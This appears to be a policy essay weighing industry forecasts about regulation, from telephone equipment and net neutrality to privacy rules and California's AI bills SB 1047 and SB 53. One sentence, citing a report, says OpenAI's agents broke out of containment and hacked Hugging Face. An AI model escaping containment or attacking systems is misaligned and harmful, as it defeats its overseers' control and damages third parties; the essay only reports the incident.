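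In *Hush-a-phone Corporation and Harry C. Tuttle, Petitioners, v. United States of America* (1956), the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, overturned the ruling. AT&T had told the court that callers who wanted privacy could cup a hand around the mouthpiece. The judges replied that a hand muffles the voice too, and that either way only the two people talking are affected.

AT&T then changed its tariff as little as it could. The new version was challenged over the Carterfone, a device that let someone on the telephone talk to someone on a two-way radio. Its inventor, Thomas Carter, sold about 3,500 of them between 1959 and 1966. According to the FCC's *Use of the Carterfone Device in Message Toll Telephone Service* (1968), AT&T predicted that outside equipment would split the responsibility for keeping the system working, and that suppliers of that equipment would resist any improvement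 that made their products obsolete. The FCC found no adequate evidence for either prediction. It struck down the ban but let telephone companies set technical standards and keep out devices that caused harm.

The companies asked the FCC to suspend the decision, warning of a possible "broad and incalculable adverse effect" on the quality and cost of service. The FCC (1968) voted four to two to suspend it temporarily, although its staff said that other parts of the tariff already protected the network.

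State regulators later tried to measure the damage from customers' equipment, using data from AT&T, which hoped to get the decision reversed. In April 1973 the regulators reported 1,523 cases of trouble with this equipment and concluded that it had harmed service, according to the online History of Computer Communications. Five weeks later the FCC reviewed the data and could not show a statistically meaningful difference between customers' equipment and the telephone companies' own. The count of faults in customers' equipment means little without the fault rate for AT&T's equipment, which also broke.

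The forecast of damage was therefore wrong, although the 1973 data come from a network that kept some safeguards. AT&T's replacement tariff still barred customers from supplying the units that send control signals to the network. The forecast of slower improvement can't be tested, because there was no second American network to compare, but the equipment market grew quickly. Companies began selling answering machines, headsets and, most importantly, modems, which let computers communicate over telephone lines. The legal scholar Jonathan Zittrain, whom Tran quotes, argues that if AT&T had won, it would have decided when and how the network carried data. In 1976 AT&T's lobbyists took a bill to Congress that would have reversed both decisions, but it failed.

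### Net neutrality, on and off

Net neutrality is a closer test of the investment claim because American regulators and courts have repeatedly imposed and removed the rules. The table draws on the history in Briglauer and Yoo's *Efficiency and Effectiveness of Net Neutrality Rules in the Mobile Sector* (2025) and Hooton's *Testing the economics of the net neutrality debate* (2019).

| Date | What changed | The argument about investment |
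|---|---|---|
| December 2010 | The FCC adopts its first binding rules | The FCC hopes openness will stimulate investment, and admits this is largely speculation |
| January 2014 | A court strikes down the core of the rules | The court rules on the FCC's legal powers |
| 2015 | The FCC adopts stricter rules | The FCC again links openness to investment, while providers and their allies argue that the rules reduce it |
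| December 2017 | The FCC votes for repeal, effective June 2018 | The FCC says the 2015 rules significantly reduced investment |
| May 2024 | The FCC restores the rules | The FCC calls the evidence "inconclusive" |
| January 2025 | A court strikes them down | The court rules on the FCC's legal powers |

The 2010 and 2015 rules differed in ways that matter for investment. Only the 2015 rules banned providers outright from selling faster delivery to websites. They also classed broadband as a telecommunications service under Title II of the Communications Act, the part of the law that covers telephone companies. That raised the possibility of later price regulation, which Hooton identifies as a separate source of uncertainty for investors.

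Economic theory does not settle whether the rules raise or lower investment. If providers can charge websites for delivery, they have more money to build with and more reason to build. But a provider that sells priority also has a reason not to add capacity, because priority is worth less when the network is less congested. Most models predict that the rules reduce investment, according to Briglauer and Yoo, but the result depends on how many providers compete and how much websites would pay.

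Both sides mostly argued about whether the rules cut investment. Hooton complains that this oversimplified a complicated question, and that nobody had agreed when a change in spending should appear.

The repeated adoption and repeal of the rules is also an imperfect test of their effect on investment. A fibre network lasts for decades, while these rules changed with the party in the White House. A provider that expected the 2015 rules to disappear had little reason to cut its plans, and one that expected them to return after 2018 had little reason to expand, so any effect on investment would be hidden. The 2024 rules don't help test the claim, because the courts blocked them within months.

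### Why spending totals don't settle it

Hooton reports that broadband providers' capital spending fell in 2015 and again in 2016, based on figures from their trade association, USTelecom. Critics of the rules had predicted a decline, but the rules are only one of several possible causes.

Network providers spend heavily when they roll out a new generation of mobile equipment or replace copper with fibre, and then they spend less for a while. A fall in 2015 could be the end of one of these periods of heavy spending.

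Timing also makes a rule's effect hard to measure. A company's spending this year often reflects decisions it made years earlier, so the effect may show up late. It may also show up early if companies expect the rule. One study in Briglauer and Yoo's review looked for an effect in providers' share prices in May 2010, seven months before the FCC adopted any binding rules.

Mergers distort company accounts too. When one provider buys another, the buyer's spending jumps although nobody has laid extra cable. Average spending per company can mislead in the opposite direction, because small new companies lower the average even as they add to the total.

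The totals also leave out part of the internet's infrastructure. Google, Amazon and Microsoft have built private networks of cables and servers, often with the servers close to users. A shift in building from providers to these companies would look like a fall in investment in totals that count only providers.

### The studies that disagree

Economists have tried to avoid these problems by using comparison groups. George Ford, chief economist of the Phoenix Center, a policy institute that opposed the 2015 rules, compared investment in American telecoms with investment in selected other industries from 1980 to 2016. In *A Review of the Internet Association's Empirical Study on Network Neutrality* (Ford 2017), he reports that he found large falls after the FCC's actions in 2010 and 2015. By his account, the FCC relied largely on the Phoenix Center's research when it found that the 2015 rules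 had cut investment.

Free Press, an advocacy group that supported the rules, objected to Ford's choice of comparison industries, which can determine the result. Suppose telecom investment grows by 2% after a rule. The rule seems to have lowered growth by four percentage points if the comparison industry grew by 6%, but to have raised it by one point if that industry grew by 1%. The choice matters especially with the 2010 date, because the economy was then recovering from a deep recession. Industries that had cut back the most had the most room to rebound, and telecom would look weak next to them for reasons unrelated to the FCC.

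Hooton, then chief economist of the Internet Association, a trade group for internet companies, reached the opposite result. He compared telecom companies with companies in other industries, using quarterly filings to the Securities and Exchange Commission from 2009 to 2018, and found that neither the 2010 nor the 2015 rules had any effect on investment. Supporters of the rules welcomed the study as proof that the FCC had repealed the rules on false grounds.

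The data do not support Hooton's result. *Statistical Negligence in Title II Impact Analysis* (Ford 2019) argues that he measured the wrong thing, an accounting entry for capital spending "incurred but not yet paid". Ford compares this to building a $2,000 deck and paying the builder $1,500 up front, which Hooton's measure would record as an investment of $500. CenturyLink was spending about $800 million a quarter in 2017, while this entry stood at about $200 million. AT&T and Verizon, the two biggest investors in the country, did not report the entry and so were missing from Hooton's telecom group, which included Roku and Madison Square Garden.

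The journal's editors later published an expression of concern about Hooton's paper. Ford (2021), in *Testing the Economics of the Net Neutrality Debate*, argued that the editors should have gone further. Ford has an obvious interest in the dispute, but he is right about the accounting entry, so Hooton's study is very weak evidence about investment in either direction. Hooton's error does not show that Ford chose the right comparison industries. But Ford correctly pointed out that Free Press was inconsistent, because it attacked his comparison group and then promoted a study that used every company outside telecom as its comparison.

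A team of European economists avoided company accounts by counting fibre connections. Briglauer, Cambini and colleagues (2022), in *Net neutrality and high-speed broadband networks*, used data on 32 OECD countries from 2000 to 2021. Their equation, leaving out the control variables, was:

ln(new fibre connections this year) = a × ln(new connections last year) + b × (rules in force) + country effect + year effect

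The country effect accounts for lasting differences such as terrain, and the year effect accounts for shocks that affect all countries. The coefficient b estimates the effect of the rules. The economists found no clear effect in the year a country adopted rules, but in the following year new fibre connections were 22% to 25% lower than they would otherwise have been. A delay makes sense because providers plan construction well ahead.

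This is the best evidence for the industry's claim, but it is fragile. The article describes the delayed effect as statistically significant at the 5% level, but its results table marks it as significant only at 10%. Another version of the calculation, which corrects a known bias from including the previous year's figure, gave an estimate of similar size that was too imprecise to distinguish from zero. A further version, meant to allow for the possibility that governments adopted rules in response to market conditions, implies a fall of between 43% and 58%. The economists preferred the smaller figures, and say low fibre construction in the early years makes percentage changes look large.

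The comparison group is also small. Of the 32 countries, only Australia and New Zealand never had rules, and both had government-led national fibre programmes. Most of the comparison is therefore between countries that adopted rules earlier and later, but EU members mostly adopted them together. The data also record rules only as present or absent, so they can't show whether a ban on blocking has the same effect as a ban on paid priority.

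Briglauer and Yoo reviewed ten empirical studies of net neutrality and counted four that measured its effect on investment. All four found a negative effect. They regard this agreement as stronger evidence because the four studies used different data and methods. Hooton's study is not among the ten. Briglauer co-wrote one of the four studies, and Yoo has argued against net neutrality since 2004.

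The four studies support the case against the 2015 rules less than the tally suggests. The 2010 share-price study and another that ended in 2014 came too early to measure the rules' effects. Ford's ended in 2016, less than two years after the rules came into force. Only the fibre study runs past the repeal, and it estimates an average across countries. None isolates what happened to American investment after the FCC removed the rules, when investment should have recovered if the industry was right.

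The prediction that net neutrality rules reduce investment was partly right for fibre in OECD countries, though the size of the reduction is very uncertain. For the American rules of 2015, the prediction still can't be tested. There is less support for the FCC's hope that openness would stimulate investment. None of the ten studies found a rise, and Romzek's *The Effect of Regulation on Broadband Markets* reports that a paper by the economists Thomas Hazlett and Joshua Wright found the link between the rules and growth "at best tenuous".

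### What supporters said repeal would bring

Supporters of net neutrality also made forecasts, saying that after the repeal providers would block or slow websites they disliked and large companies would buy fast lanes that new competitors could not afford. The Center for Media and Democracy, a campaigning research group, wrote on its site Exposed by CMD that average users "will be stuck in the slow lanes".

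The widespread blocking did not happen, and neither did a general market in paid fast lanes. In *The Future of Technology is Tough to Predict*, written for the American Consumer Institute, Price (2024) says that "none of these dreaded outcomes ever materialized". Price gives no measurements, and "none" is too strong for the evidence because users can't easily detect occasional slowing of particular services. But nothing on the predicted scale occurred between the repeal and 2024. One of the ten studies in Briglauer and Yoo's review used 215,000 speed tests of American mobile providers from 2018 and found no significant effect on how much people used apps.

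It is less clear why the predicted blocking did not happen. Several states passed net neutrality laws after the repeal, and a national provider may have found it simpler to follow them everywhere than to run its network differently by state. Providers also knew that a future FCC might bring the rules back, and that a scandal would make this more likely. Nobody has determined how much these influences mattered, since blocking may never have been profitable anyway.

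Large companies may also have had little need to buy a fast lane. Briglauer and colleagues point out that Google, Netflix and Facebook already deliver much of their traffic from servers inside or near providers' networks, which speeds it up without breaking net neutrality rules. Even before the repeal, then, large companies had a form of the advantage that supporters of the rules feared.

The forecast of widespread blocking and slow lanes therefore failed, but the more careful claim that repeal would leave providers free under federal rules to do these things was correct. As with the jail warning about SB 1047, the most alarming claim was wrong.

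Price concludes that lawmakers should stop trying to predict the harms of AI and regulate only proven ones. The failed forecasts are a fair reason to be sceptical of confident predictions, but Price's conclusion also relies on forecasts. In the same article, Price writes that restored net neutrality rules were likely to harm investment and that pre-emptive laws are "doomed to fail". Failed forecasts in one dispute are also weak evidence about the risks in another. Blocking a website is visible and reversible, so waiting for proof did little harm. Whether the same is true of AI depends on the harm in question.

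### Forecasts about AI investment

Telecom offers some support for the idea that rules can affect how much large companies build. But net neutrality restricted what providers could sell and raised the prospect of price controls, while SB 53 and the RAISE Act are mainly disclosure laws and don't regulate prices. The argument that rules discourage investment by reducing expected revenue is therefore much weaker for these laws. It would be stronger for a law that delayed model releases or made developers liable for what users did with their models, so a forecast about investment should specify the kind of rule.

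Total spending will be a poor test of the forecast that SB 53 will reduce AI investment, just as it was for broadband rules. Investment could keep growing even if the law holds it back, because the AI boom has other causes, and it could fall because investors decided that companies had built too much.

Studying share prices can partly solve this problem and the lack of similar developers not covered by the law. Hazlett used them to study the 2015 net neutrality rules and found modest losses for internet providers and no effect on the content companies the rules were supposed to help. Researchers could do the same for listed AI companies and chipmakers around the days when SB 1047 advanced or Newsom vetoed it. This would measure how investors expected the law to affect profits, which are only one influence on how much a company builds. It would also miss developers that were not publicly traded.

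Anyone forecasting a rule's effect on construction needs to set a baseline in advance. For example, they could predict that developers covered by SB 53 will, within three years, spend at least 10% less on computing and data centres than they had planned before the law passed. Companies have those plans and could publish them with the prediction.

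## The claim that compliance costs too much and falls on small firms

Companies also object to the plain cost of obeying a rule. In its August 2024 letter about SB 1047, Andreessen Horowitz wrote that certifying risks to the state would "substantially increase the costs of AI development". Large software companies have "armies of lawyers", the firm added, while start-ups must pay for outside counsel, so the market would become more concentrated. That passage runs three claims together:

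1. The total cost of the rule is large.
2. Small firms pay more of it for each dollar of revenue.
3. Large firms therefore gain market share.

A costly rule doesn't necessarily burden small firms more, because the cost may be proportional to each firm's size. Even when a rule does burden small firms more, they may not lose customers as a result.

### How forecasts of total cost turned out

Most of the evidence on total cost comes from environmental and workplace safety rules, because American agencies have long had to publish cost estimates for major rules. Harrington, Morgenstern and Nelson (1999), in *On the Accuracy of Regulatory Cost Estimates*, compared the estimates for 25 rules with later studies of the actual costs. They called an estimate accurate if the later figure was within 25% of it or inside its stated margin of error.

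| What regulators estimated | Accurate | Too high | Too low | Unclear |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount of pollution or other harm reduced | 10 | 9 | 4 | 2 |
| Cost per unit of reduction | 7 | 12 | 6 | 0 |
| Total cost | 5 | 12 | 2 | 6 |

Regulators overestimated the total cost of 12 rules and underestimated it for two. The paper's abstract gives six underestimates of total cost, but six is the number of underestimates of cost per unit.

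The estimates were too high partly because companies found cheaper ways to comply than expected. Early industry forecasts for cutting sulphur dioxide from power stations ran as high as $1,500 a ton, but by the late 1990s a permit to emit a ton cost about $150. Officials expected a limit on a chemical residue to force farmers to destroy at least 17,000 cattle, but the farmers changed their practices and destroyed three.

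Spending on a rule can also fall short of predictions because firms don't fully comply or because agencies weaken the rule. Steelmakers spent far less than expected on a 1976 standard for coke ovens, mainly because many did not fully comply. Harrington and colleagues point out that society gets less benefit in such cases. Agencies tend to soften a rule between proposing it and publishing it, and one study found cost-saving changes in all 12 rules it examined. Harrington and colleagues suspect that agencies often don't update their cost estimates after these changes, but the researchers have only anecdotal evidence for this.

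In fairness to industry, a low final cost doesn't prove that companies' first forecast was scaremongering. They may have protested, won a delay and used it to develop a cheaper method, while immediate compliance might have cost nearly as much as they forecast.

The 25 estimates came from regulators. Harrington and colleagues left out industry forecasts because firms have a reason to exaggerate. *Do Regulators Overestimate the Costs of Regulation?* (Simpson 2011) reviews studies that found industry forecasts were less accurate than regulators'. The economist Hart Hodges looked at 12 rules, concentrating on industry estimates, and found that every estimate was too high and 11 were more than double the later cost. A study of vehicle and fuel rules found that the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) predicted price changes more accurately than industry did.

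### Why an average ratio above one does not prove bias

Simpson, who worked at the EPA, objected to how people read these studies. Readers often divide each cost estimate by the later cost, average the results, and treat an average above one as proof that regulators exaggerate costs.

If a rule is equally likely to cost $50 million or $150 million, the best estimate is $100 million, which is right on average. That estimate is twice the actual cost if the rule costs $50 million, and two-thirds of the actual cost if it costs $150 million. These two ratios average 1⅓, so an unbiased regulator appears to overestimate costs by a third.

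Counting how many estimates were too high has a similar flaw. If a regulator estimates that ten rules will cost $100 million each, and nine cost $80 million and one costs $280 million, then nine of the ten estimates were too high. But the total is exactly the $1 billion forecast. Simpson gives reasons to expect costs to be this lopsided. For example, total cost is the cost per firm multiplied by the number of firms, and occasionally both are much higher than expected.

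Simpson then tested for bias by checking whether later costs rose one for one with the estimates. They rose by 0.948 for each unit of estimated cost, which is too close to 1 to show bias. But only 18 rules had usable figures, and a sample that small could miss a moderate bias. Individual estimates were also inaccurate, ranging from about a fifth of the later cost to 11 times it.

This objection is a better defense of regulators than of industry. Eleven of the 12 rules Hodges studied cost less than half their forecasts, so for the forecasts to be right on average, the remaining rule would have had to cost more than six times its forecast. It cost less than its forecast. The objection that Hodges picked unusual cases is more serious, since researchers tend to study rules with famous forecasts. Harrington and colleagues add that Hodges compared some forecasts with later forecasts instead of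 actual costs.

More recently, Fraas, Kopits and Wolverton (2021) reviewed 28 studies of 13 EPA rules in *A Retrospective Review of Retrospective Cost Analyses* and found that only a few of the studies addressed total cost. They call the earlier findings of overestimation "largely suggestive", partly because earlier reviews reused many of the same cases. Their clearest result is that for nearly 70% of the rules, firms complied in substantially different ways from those the agency had assumed.

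All of these comparisons also cover mainly direct spending. Managers' time, abandoned projects and slower innovation rarely appear in the estimates or the later measurements. In economic models that Harrington and colleagues cite, the long-run cost of environmental regulation is 30% to 50% higher than direct spending. If direct spending was less than half the forecast, the total would still be well below the forecast after a 50% increase.

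Industry's forecasts for pollution and workplace rules were therefore partly right. The rules did impose costs, but these were usually much smaller than predicted. There is strong evidence that regulators' individual estimates miss by a wide margin, but only weak evidence that they are biased in one direction overall.

### Three digital rules

California's estimate for its 2018 privacy act is probably the best-known cost figure for an American technology rule. In 2019 consultants working for the state estimated that complying would initially cost up to about $55 billion, or 1.8% of the state's economy. They assumed that a firm with fewer than 20 employees would spend $50,000 and one with more than 500 would spend $2 million, and multiplied these amounts by the number of firms covered.

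The $55 billion estimate was very uncertain. The act covered a small firm if it handled the personal information of 50,000 people, households or devices a year, which a website could do with 137 new visitors a day. The consultants' estimates of how many firms were covered ranged from about 15,600 to 570,000. Their separate estimate of the cost of the attorney general's detailed regulations was correspondingly wide, from $467 million to about $16.5 billion over ten years. They reached the $55 billion figure by assuming that the act covered three-quarters of firms with less than $25 million in revenue.

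Nobody seems to have measured what Californian firms spent, so the forecast remains untested. A survey of a few hundred firms could have settled the most doubtful part, how many small businesses did anything to comply.

In late 2024 the California Privacy Protection Agency estimated that its draft rules on automated decisions, cybersecurity audits and risk assessments would cost businesses about $3.5 billion in the first year. After business groups objected, the board narrowed the rules in 2025, limiting the automated-decision part to systems that replace or substantially replace human judgement. The agency lowered its first-year estimate to about $1.2 billion, so the $3.5 billion figure is out of date and applies to rules that never took effect. Duties for automated decisions begin in January 2027, and the first spending figures can't come before then.

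In an older case, from November 2003 the FCC required wireless carriers in large American cities to let customers keep their phone numbers when they switched companies. The carriers had fought this for years. Their trade group forecast that it would cost about $1 billion in the first year and $500 million a year after that. Carriers also argued that customers already switched often and that the money would be better spent on coverage.

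Minjung Park's *The Economic Impact of Wireless Number Portability* (2011) found that after the change, prices fell by about 1% for calling plans with few minutes, 5% for medium plans and 7% for large ones. This is what one would expect once customers could leave more easily. The drop contradicts any suggestion that plans would become more expensive, although several carriers added a monthly fee to bills to recover the cost of the change. It doesn't show that the carriers' cost forecast was wrong, because a carrier can spend a great deal on new systems and still have to cut prices.

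### Who bears the cost, and who gains

Much of the cost of complying is fixed. A privacy policy costs about as much to draft for a firm with ten employees as for one with a thousand. Under the consultants' assumptions for California, a firm with 10 employees would pay $5,000 per employee, while a firm with 5,000 would pay $400. Later studies of profits are better evidence than these assumptions about spending.

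Chinchih Chen, Carl Benedikt Frey and Giorgio Presidente estimated that the profits of firms exposed to the GDPR fell by 8% on average. The fall was almost twice as large for small technology companies, while the largest ones, such as Google and Facebook, lost little or nothing. The other studies in Johnson's review had similar results, so the claim that small firms bear more of the burden has held up for this law.

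Two teams used data on websites to study whether large firms then gain market share. A typical site uses outside vendors for advertising, visitor statistics and similar services, and a vendor's market share can be measured by how many sites use it. Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg, in *Privacy and Market Concentration* (2023), followed more than 27,000 popular websites. In the week after the GDPR became enforceable, sites cut their use of vendors by 15% for visitors from the EU. They were more likely to keep the big vendors, and concentration among vendors rose by 17%.

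That measure adds up the squares of the vendors' market shares, so it rises when business shifts towards the largest vendor even if every vendor shrinks. Suppose two vendors each serve 50 websites, and then one drops to 45 and the other to 35. Both have lost customers, but the first vendor's share has grown from 50% to 56%.

Much the same thing happened to Google. *Regulatory Spillovers and Data Governance* (Peukert, Bechtold and colleagues, 2022) tracked more than 110,000 websites for a year before the GDPR and six months after. All the vendors lost business, but Google lost relatively less and gained significant market share in advertising and analytics. A company can sincerely oppose a law that strengthens it against competitors if the law also shrinks its business, so opposition from large companies is poor evidence that a rule won't favour them over smaller competitors.

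Johnson, Shriver and Goldberg found that by the end of 2018 the overall rise in concentration had disappeared, along with the cut in vendors, but the rise persisted among advertising vendors, the group that regulators watched most closely. Both studies count websites rather than revenue. The prediction that the GDPR would help large firms take market share was partly right.

### Did SB 1047 reach start-ups?

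SB 1047 was meant to avoid burdening small firms by covering only models that took more than 10^26 operations and more than $100 million to train. Andreessen Horowitz called the thresholds "arbitrary and shifting" and argued that the bill would reach start-ups anyway.

The firm wrote that even early-stage start-ups "routinely exceed" $100 million in training costs, citing start-ups that had raised more than that from investors. But the threshold applied to the cost of training one model. A start-up that raised $150 million and spent it on staff, data and several models would not necessarily have crossed it. The firm was right that the bill had no exemption for young companies, so a well-funded start-up with a few dozen employees would have had the same duties as Google.

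The firm also claimed that anyone who modified a covered model "in any way" would be subject to the law. But its own letter quotes a limit under which fine-tuning (further training of an existing model) created a new covered model only if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations. The firm did identify a real gap, since the July text attached no cost condition to that limit. The Legislature added one, set at $10 million, in August.

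Andreessen Horowitz also forecast that the number of covered models would at least triple within a year, because training compute was growing by a factor of 4.1 a year. It called it "a virtual certainty" that the thresholds would soon cover many start-ups. The firm started from three models that it believed were above 3 × 10^25 operations: Google's Gemini 1.0 Ultra, Meta's Llama 3.1 and OpenAI's GPT-4. But that was the threshold for fine-tuning. The threshold for newly trained models was 10^26, and published estimates put all three below it. Even a tripling would have meant about nine models, and the first three came from Google, Meta and the best-funded start-up in the field.

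The letter also cited Moore's law, the steady improvement in computer chips, and pointed to export controls from the 1990s whose limits on "supercomputers" would now catch a smartphone. This argument doesn't hold for newly trained models because of the cost condition. Suppose 10^26 operations cost $100 million one year and $50 million a few years later. A start-up could then afford to exceed the compute threshold, but its model would be exempt because it cost too little. The objection would apply to a rule with only a compute threshold.

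*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), published in December 2026 by Anthropic's chief science officer, provides evidence about the compute forecast. It reports that Anthropic trained most of the models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the state of the art, with under 10^26 operations. The company clarified that this figure includes the later stages of training, according to *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong.

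At the growth rate in Andreessen Horowitz's letter, a developer with a model at 3 × 10^25 operations in mid-2024 would have reached about 5 × 10^26 two years later. Anthropic, one of the world's richest AI companies, says it trained most of its models with less than 10^26, so it seems unlikely that many start-ups were using more. However, that statement covers only one company and most of its models, and a reply on LessWrong by Vladimir Nesov suggests that Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, did use more than 10^26. On this evidence, the forecast that the threshold would soon cover start-ups failed, though a count of start-ups' training runs would be a better test.

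The charge that the threshold was arbitrary has fared much better. Methods improved so much that developers could build leading models below the threshold, so SB 1047 would have missed most of Anthropic's 2026 releases. Andreessen Horowitz expected the threshold to cover too many companies, but the larger problem has been that it covers too few models. SB 53 has the same problem because it uses the same figure of 10^26.

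Developers are now discussing other measures. Kaplan was responding to a proposal by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, to base limits partly on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Loss reflects better methods as well as more computing, but not what a model learns in later training, when developers teach it to write code and solve scientific problems. A limit based on loss alone could therefore also miss capable models.

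SB 53 protects small companies more directly than SB 1047 did, by reserving its heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. If compliance cost each of them $2 million, the amount California's consultants once assumed for a large firm under the privacy act, it would take at most 0.4% of revenue. Nobody has published the real figure, which may be several times higher, but it would have to be far higher to threaten a company of that size. The burden could grow, since the state announced next steps towards mandatory safety standards in November 2026 (Governor of California, *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger*, 2026). *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026) also lists which companies the law should cover among the main choices still facing the state.

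Start-ups could still bear indirect costs. Andreessen Horowitz pointed out that a business built on someone else's model could suddenly lose it if the attorney general ordered a shutdown under SB 1047. A size threshold for developers would not remove that risk, but SB 53 avoids it by leaving out the shutdown power.

The narrower law, SB 53, is cheaper to comply with partly because it requires less, much as the coke oven standard was cheap because many steelmakers did not follow it. Pho (2026) reports in *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* that after OpenAI's agents broke out of containment and hacked the AI platform Hugging Face, the state said the incident fell below SB 53's reporting threshold. Wiener, who wrote both bills, says Newsom made a mistake when he vetoed SB 1047 and signed the narrower law.

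## The claim that existing law is enough

Critics of broad AI laws respond to incidents like the Hugging Face hack by saying that older laws on fraud, discrimination, hacking and dangerous products apply whether or not someone uses AI, so a new statute adds little except paperwork. Andreessen Horowitz made this argument about SB 1047, pointing out that large cyberattacks are already a federal crime. Some regulators partly agree. By 2023 federal agencies had declared that automation was no excuse for breaking existing rules, according to *Four Lessons from Historical Tech Regulation to Aid AI Policymaking* from CSIS, a Washington think tank.

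The short version of the argument is that AI fraud is still fraud. For existing law to be enough, though, four things must be true of the harm in question:

1. Current law already forbids it.
2. The law reaches the party responsible.
3. Someone has the power and the means to enforce the law.
4. The remedy deters others.

Someone who clones a voice to trick a pensioner out of her savings commits fraud, so existing law already covers the act. But people are still exposed if the company that sold the cloning tool isn't responsible, the police can't find the caller, or the likely sentence wouldn't deter other scammers.

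A law can forbid a harm without holding the company responsible for it to account. In the first American case of its kind, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian after its software failed to recognise that she was crossing the street. Prosecutors charged the person behind the wheel but not Uber. CSIS adds that contracts and private settlements resolve most disputes over faulty software, so courts have said little about what software makers owe the people they injure.

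Restated as a forecast, the claim is that when AI causes a particular kind of harm, someone will win an adequate remedy under laws already in force. (Companies rarely give a period. Five years seems fair, given how long federal lawsuits take.)

### Privacy enforcement without a privacy law

For decades, the United States has tried relying on existing law to protect privacy. Congress has never passed a general privacy statute, even though the Federal Trade Commission, the main consumer protection agency, recommended one in 2000. In *Debunking Myths About AI Laws and the Proposed Moratorium*, Williams and Winters (2025) write that their two consumer groups have been asking for one for more than 25 years. ITIF, usually a critic of technology regulation, also thinks Congress should have acted years ago. In *Will AI Regulation "Avoid Past Mistakes" or Just Make Different Ones?*, it blames the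 deadlock on disputes over private lawsuits, state laws and the form of consent.

The FTC instead used Section 5 of the FTC Act, which bans "unfair or deceptive acts or practices" in commerce. The ban on deception works best against companies that break their promises, so it is harder to use against a company that promises its users very little.

In August 2012 the FTC finalised a settlement order that banned Facebook from misrepresenting how it shared personal information and required it to run a reasonable privacy programme. At the time, an app that one person installed could collect data about that person's friends. The FTC (2019) alleged that four months after the order, Facebook removed a notice about this from its main privacy page and kept sharing friends' data. People who chose the most restrictive settings on that page could still have their data shared unless they also found a separate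 page for apps. Facebook announced in April 2014 that it would stop the sharing, but it gave existing apps another year, and the FTC alleged that some sharing continued until at least June 2018.

Data on up to 87 million Facebook users ended up with Cambridge Analytica, a political consultancy, according to Free Press' *Facebook's FTC Settlement Falls Short of the Oversight Needed* (2019). The FTC opened its investigation shortly after the scandal broke in 2018, when its order against Facebook had already been in force for more than five years.

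In July 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion, about 9% of its 2018 revenue and almost 20 times the largest privacy penalty any government had imposed before. A new 20-year order required the company to set up an independent privacy committee on its board, review the privacy effects of every new product, and report any breach affecting 500 or more users within 30 days. Mark Zuckerberg must also certify compliance, and he faces civil and criminal penalties if he certifies falsely.

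That last duty closely resembles SB 1047's perjury clause, which opponents described as a threat to jail developers. The FTC obtained it under a general statute, which supports relying on existing law. But the duty binds only one company, and the FTC secured it only after years of alleged violations. New America's *FTC Announces Historic, Yet Insufficient, Settlement with Facebook for Privacy Violations* (2019) called the penalty too small, and two of the five commissioners voted against the deal.

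The FTC could fine Facebook because the company was already under an order. A first violation of Section 5 normally leads to an order to stop, not a fine. Until 2021, the agency could still get money from first-time violators by suing under Section 13(b) of the act. That section lets it go straight to a federal court for an injunction, and for decades courts also ordered companies in these cases to repay customers or give up their profits.

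The Supreme Court closed that route in April 2021 in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC*. A lower court had upheld a $1.27 billion award against a payday lender (Morrison Foerster, 2021). All nine justices held that Section 13(b) allows injunctions but not repayment. The FTC's acting chair said the agency had lost "the strongest tool we had" to help consumers.

The FTC must now win an administrative case and then bring a second lawsuit to recover money for a first violation, according to the Congressional Research Service's *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021). In the second case it must prove that a reasonable person would have known the conduct was dishonest or fraudulent. The agency can still fine companies that break its orders or certain rules, and collect money under narrower statutes such as the children's privacy law. A bill introduced in spring 2021 would have restored the lost power,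 but it did not become law. The US Chamber of Commerce, the main business lobby, suggested that any such bill should also require proof of dishonesty or fraud. A lobby can reasonably want that safeguard, but it would weaken the remedy, and the argument that existing law is enough depends on a strong remedy.

A company that cares only about money will avoid a deceptive practice if the chance of being caught, multiplied by the penalty, exceeds the gain. Suppose the practice earns $100 million and the FTC catches one such company in four. The penalty would have to exceed $400 million, so repaying the $100 million would not be enough, and an order to stop would let the company keep what it had already earned. Legal fees and bad publicity also discourage deception, but few companies attract as much publicity as Facebook did.

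The claim that existing law is enough was partly right about privacy. The FTC used its general power to obtain a record penalty and close supervision of one of the world's largest companies, but this took an order, a scandal and nearly seven years. A dedicated privacy law might not have been faster, since European regulators were also slow to enforce the GDPR against online tracking.

### What companies argue in court

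The tech industry tells lawmakers that existing law already covers AI, but in two prominent lawsuits, AI companies have argued that particular laws do not cover them.

The first concerns hiring software. Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 with a disability, sued the software company Workday in 2023. He alleges that companies using its platform turned him down for more than 100 jobs, often within minutes. His claims rely on disparate impact, the rule that a practice can be illegal if it screens out one group more than others, even if nobody intended it to.

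The law forbids discrimination in hiring, but employment law is written mainly for employers. Mobley does not allege that Workday was his employer, as Law and the Workplace (2025) explains. He argues instead that the company acted as an agent of the employers who bought its software. Judge Rita Lin dismissed his first complaint but let an amended one proceed. In May 2025 she allowed his lawyers to notify other applicants over 40 that they could join the age claim.

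Workday has kept contesting how far the law reaches. The table draws on HR Dive, Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*, and *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion* by Maatman, Brown and Underwood.

| What Workday argued | What Judge Lin decided in 2026 |
|---|---|
| The federal age discrimination law does not cover job applicants | Rejected in March. In July she refused to allow an immediate appeal |
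| California's discrimination law does not apply to people outside the state seeking jobs elsewhere | Rejected in June, because Workday allegedly ran the screening from its California headquarters |
| An agent is liable under California law only if its customer is | Rejected in June. A vendor answers directly for its own conduct |
| Attorney-client privilege protects its bias-testing data | Accepted in June |

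Lin dismissed some other claims, and no court has decided whether the software discriminates. Workday denies that it does and says its technology looks only at job qualifications, according to *Workday AI bias case moves forward, putting HR hiring tools on notice* (Sellers, 2026). So far the case supports the view that existing law can reach a new kind of company, though it has taken more than three years to get to this point. Colorado's repealed 2024 law would have explicitly covered the makers of hiring software.

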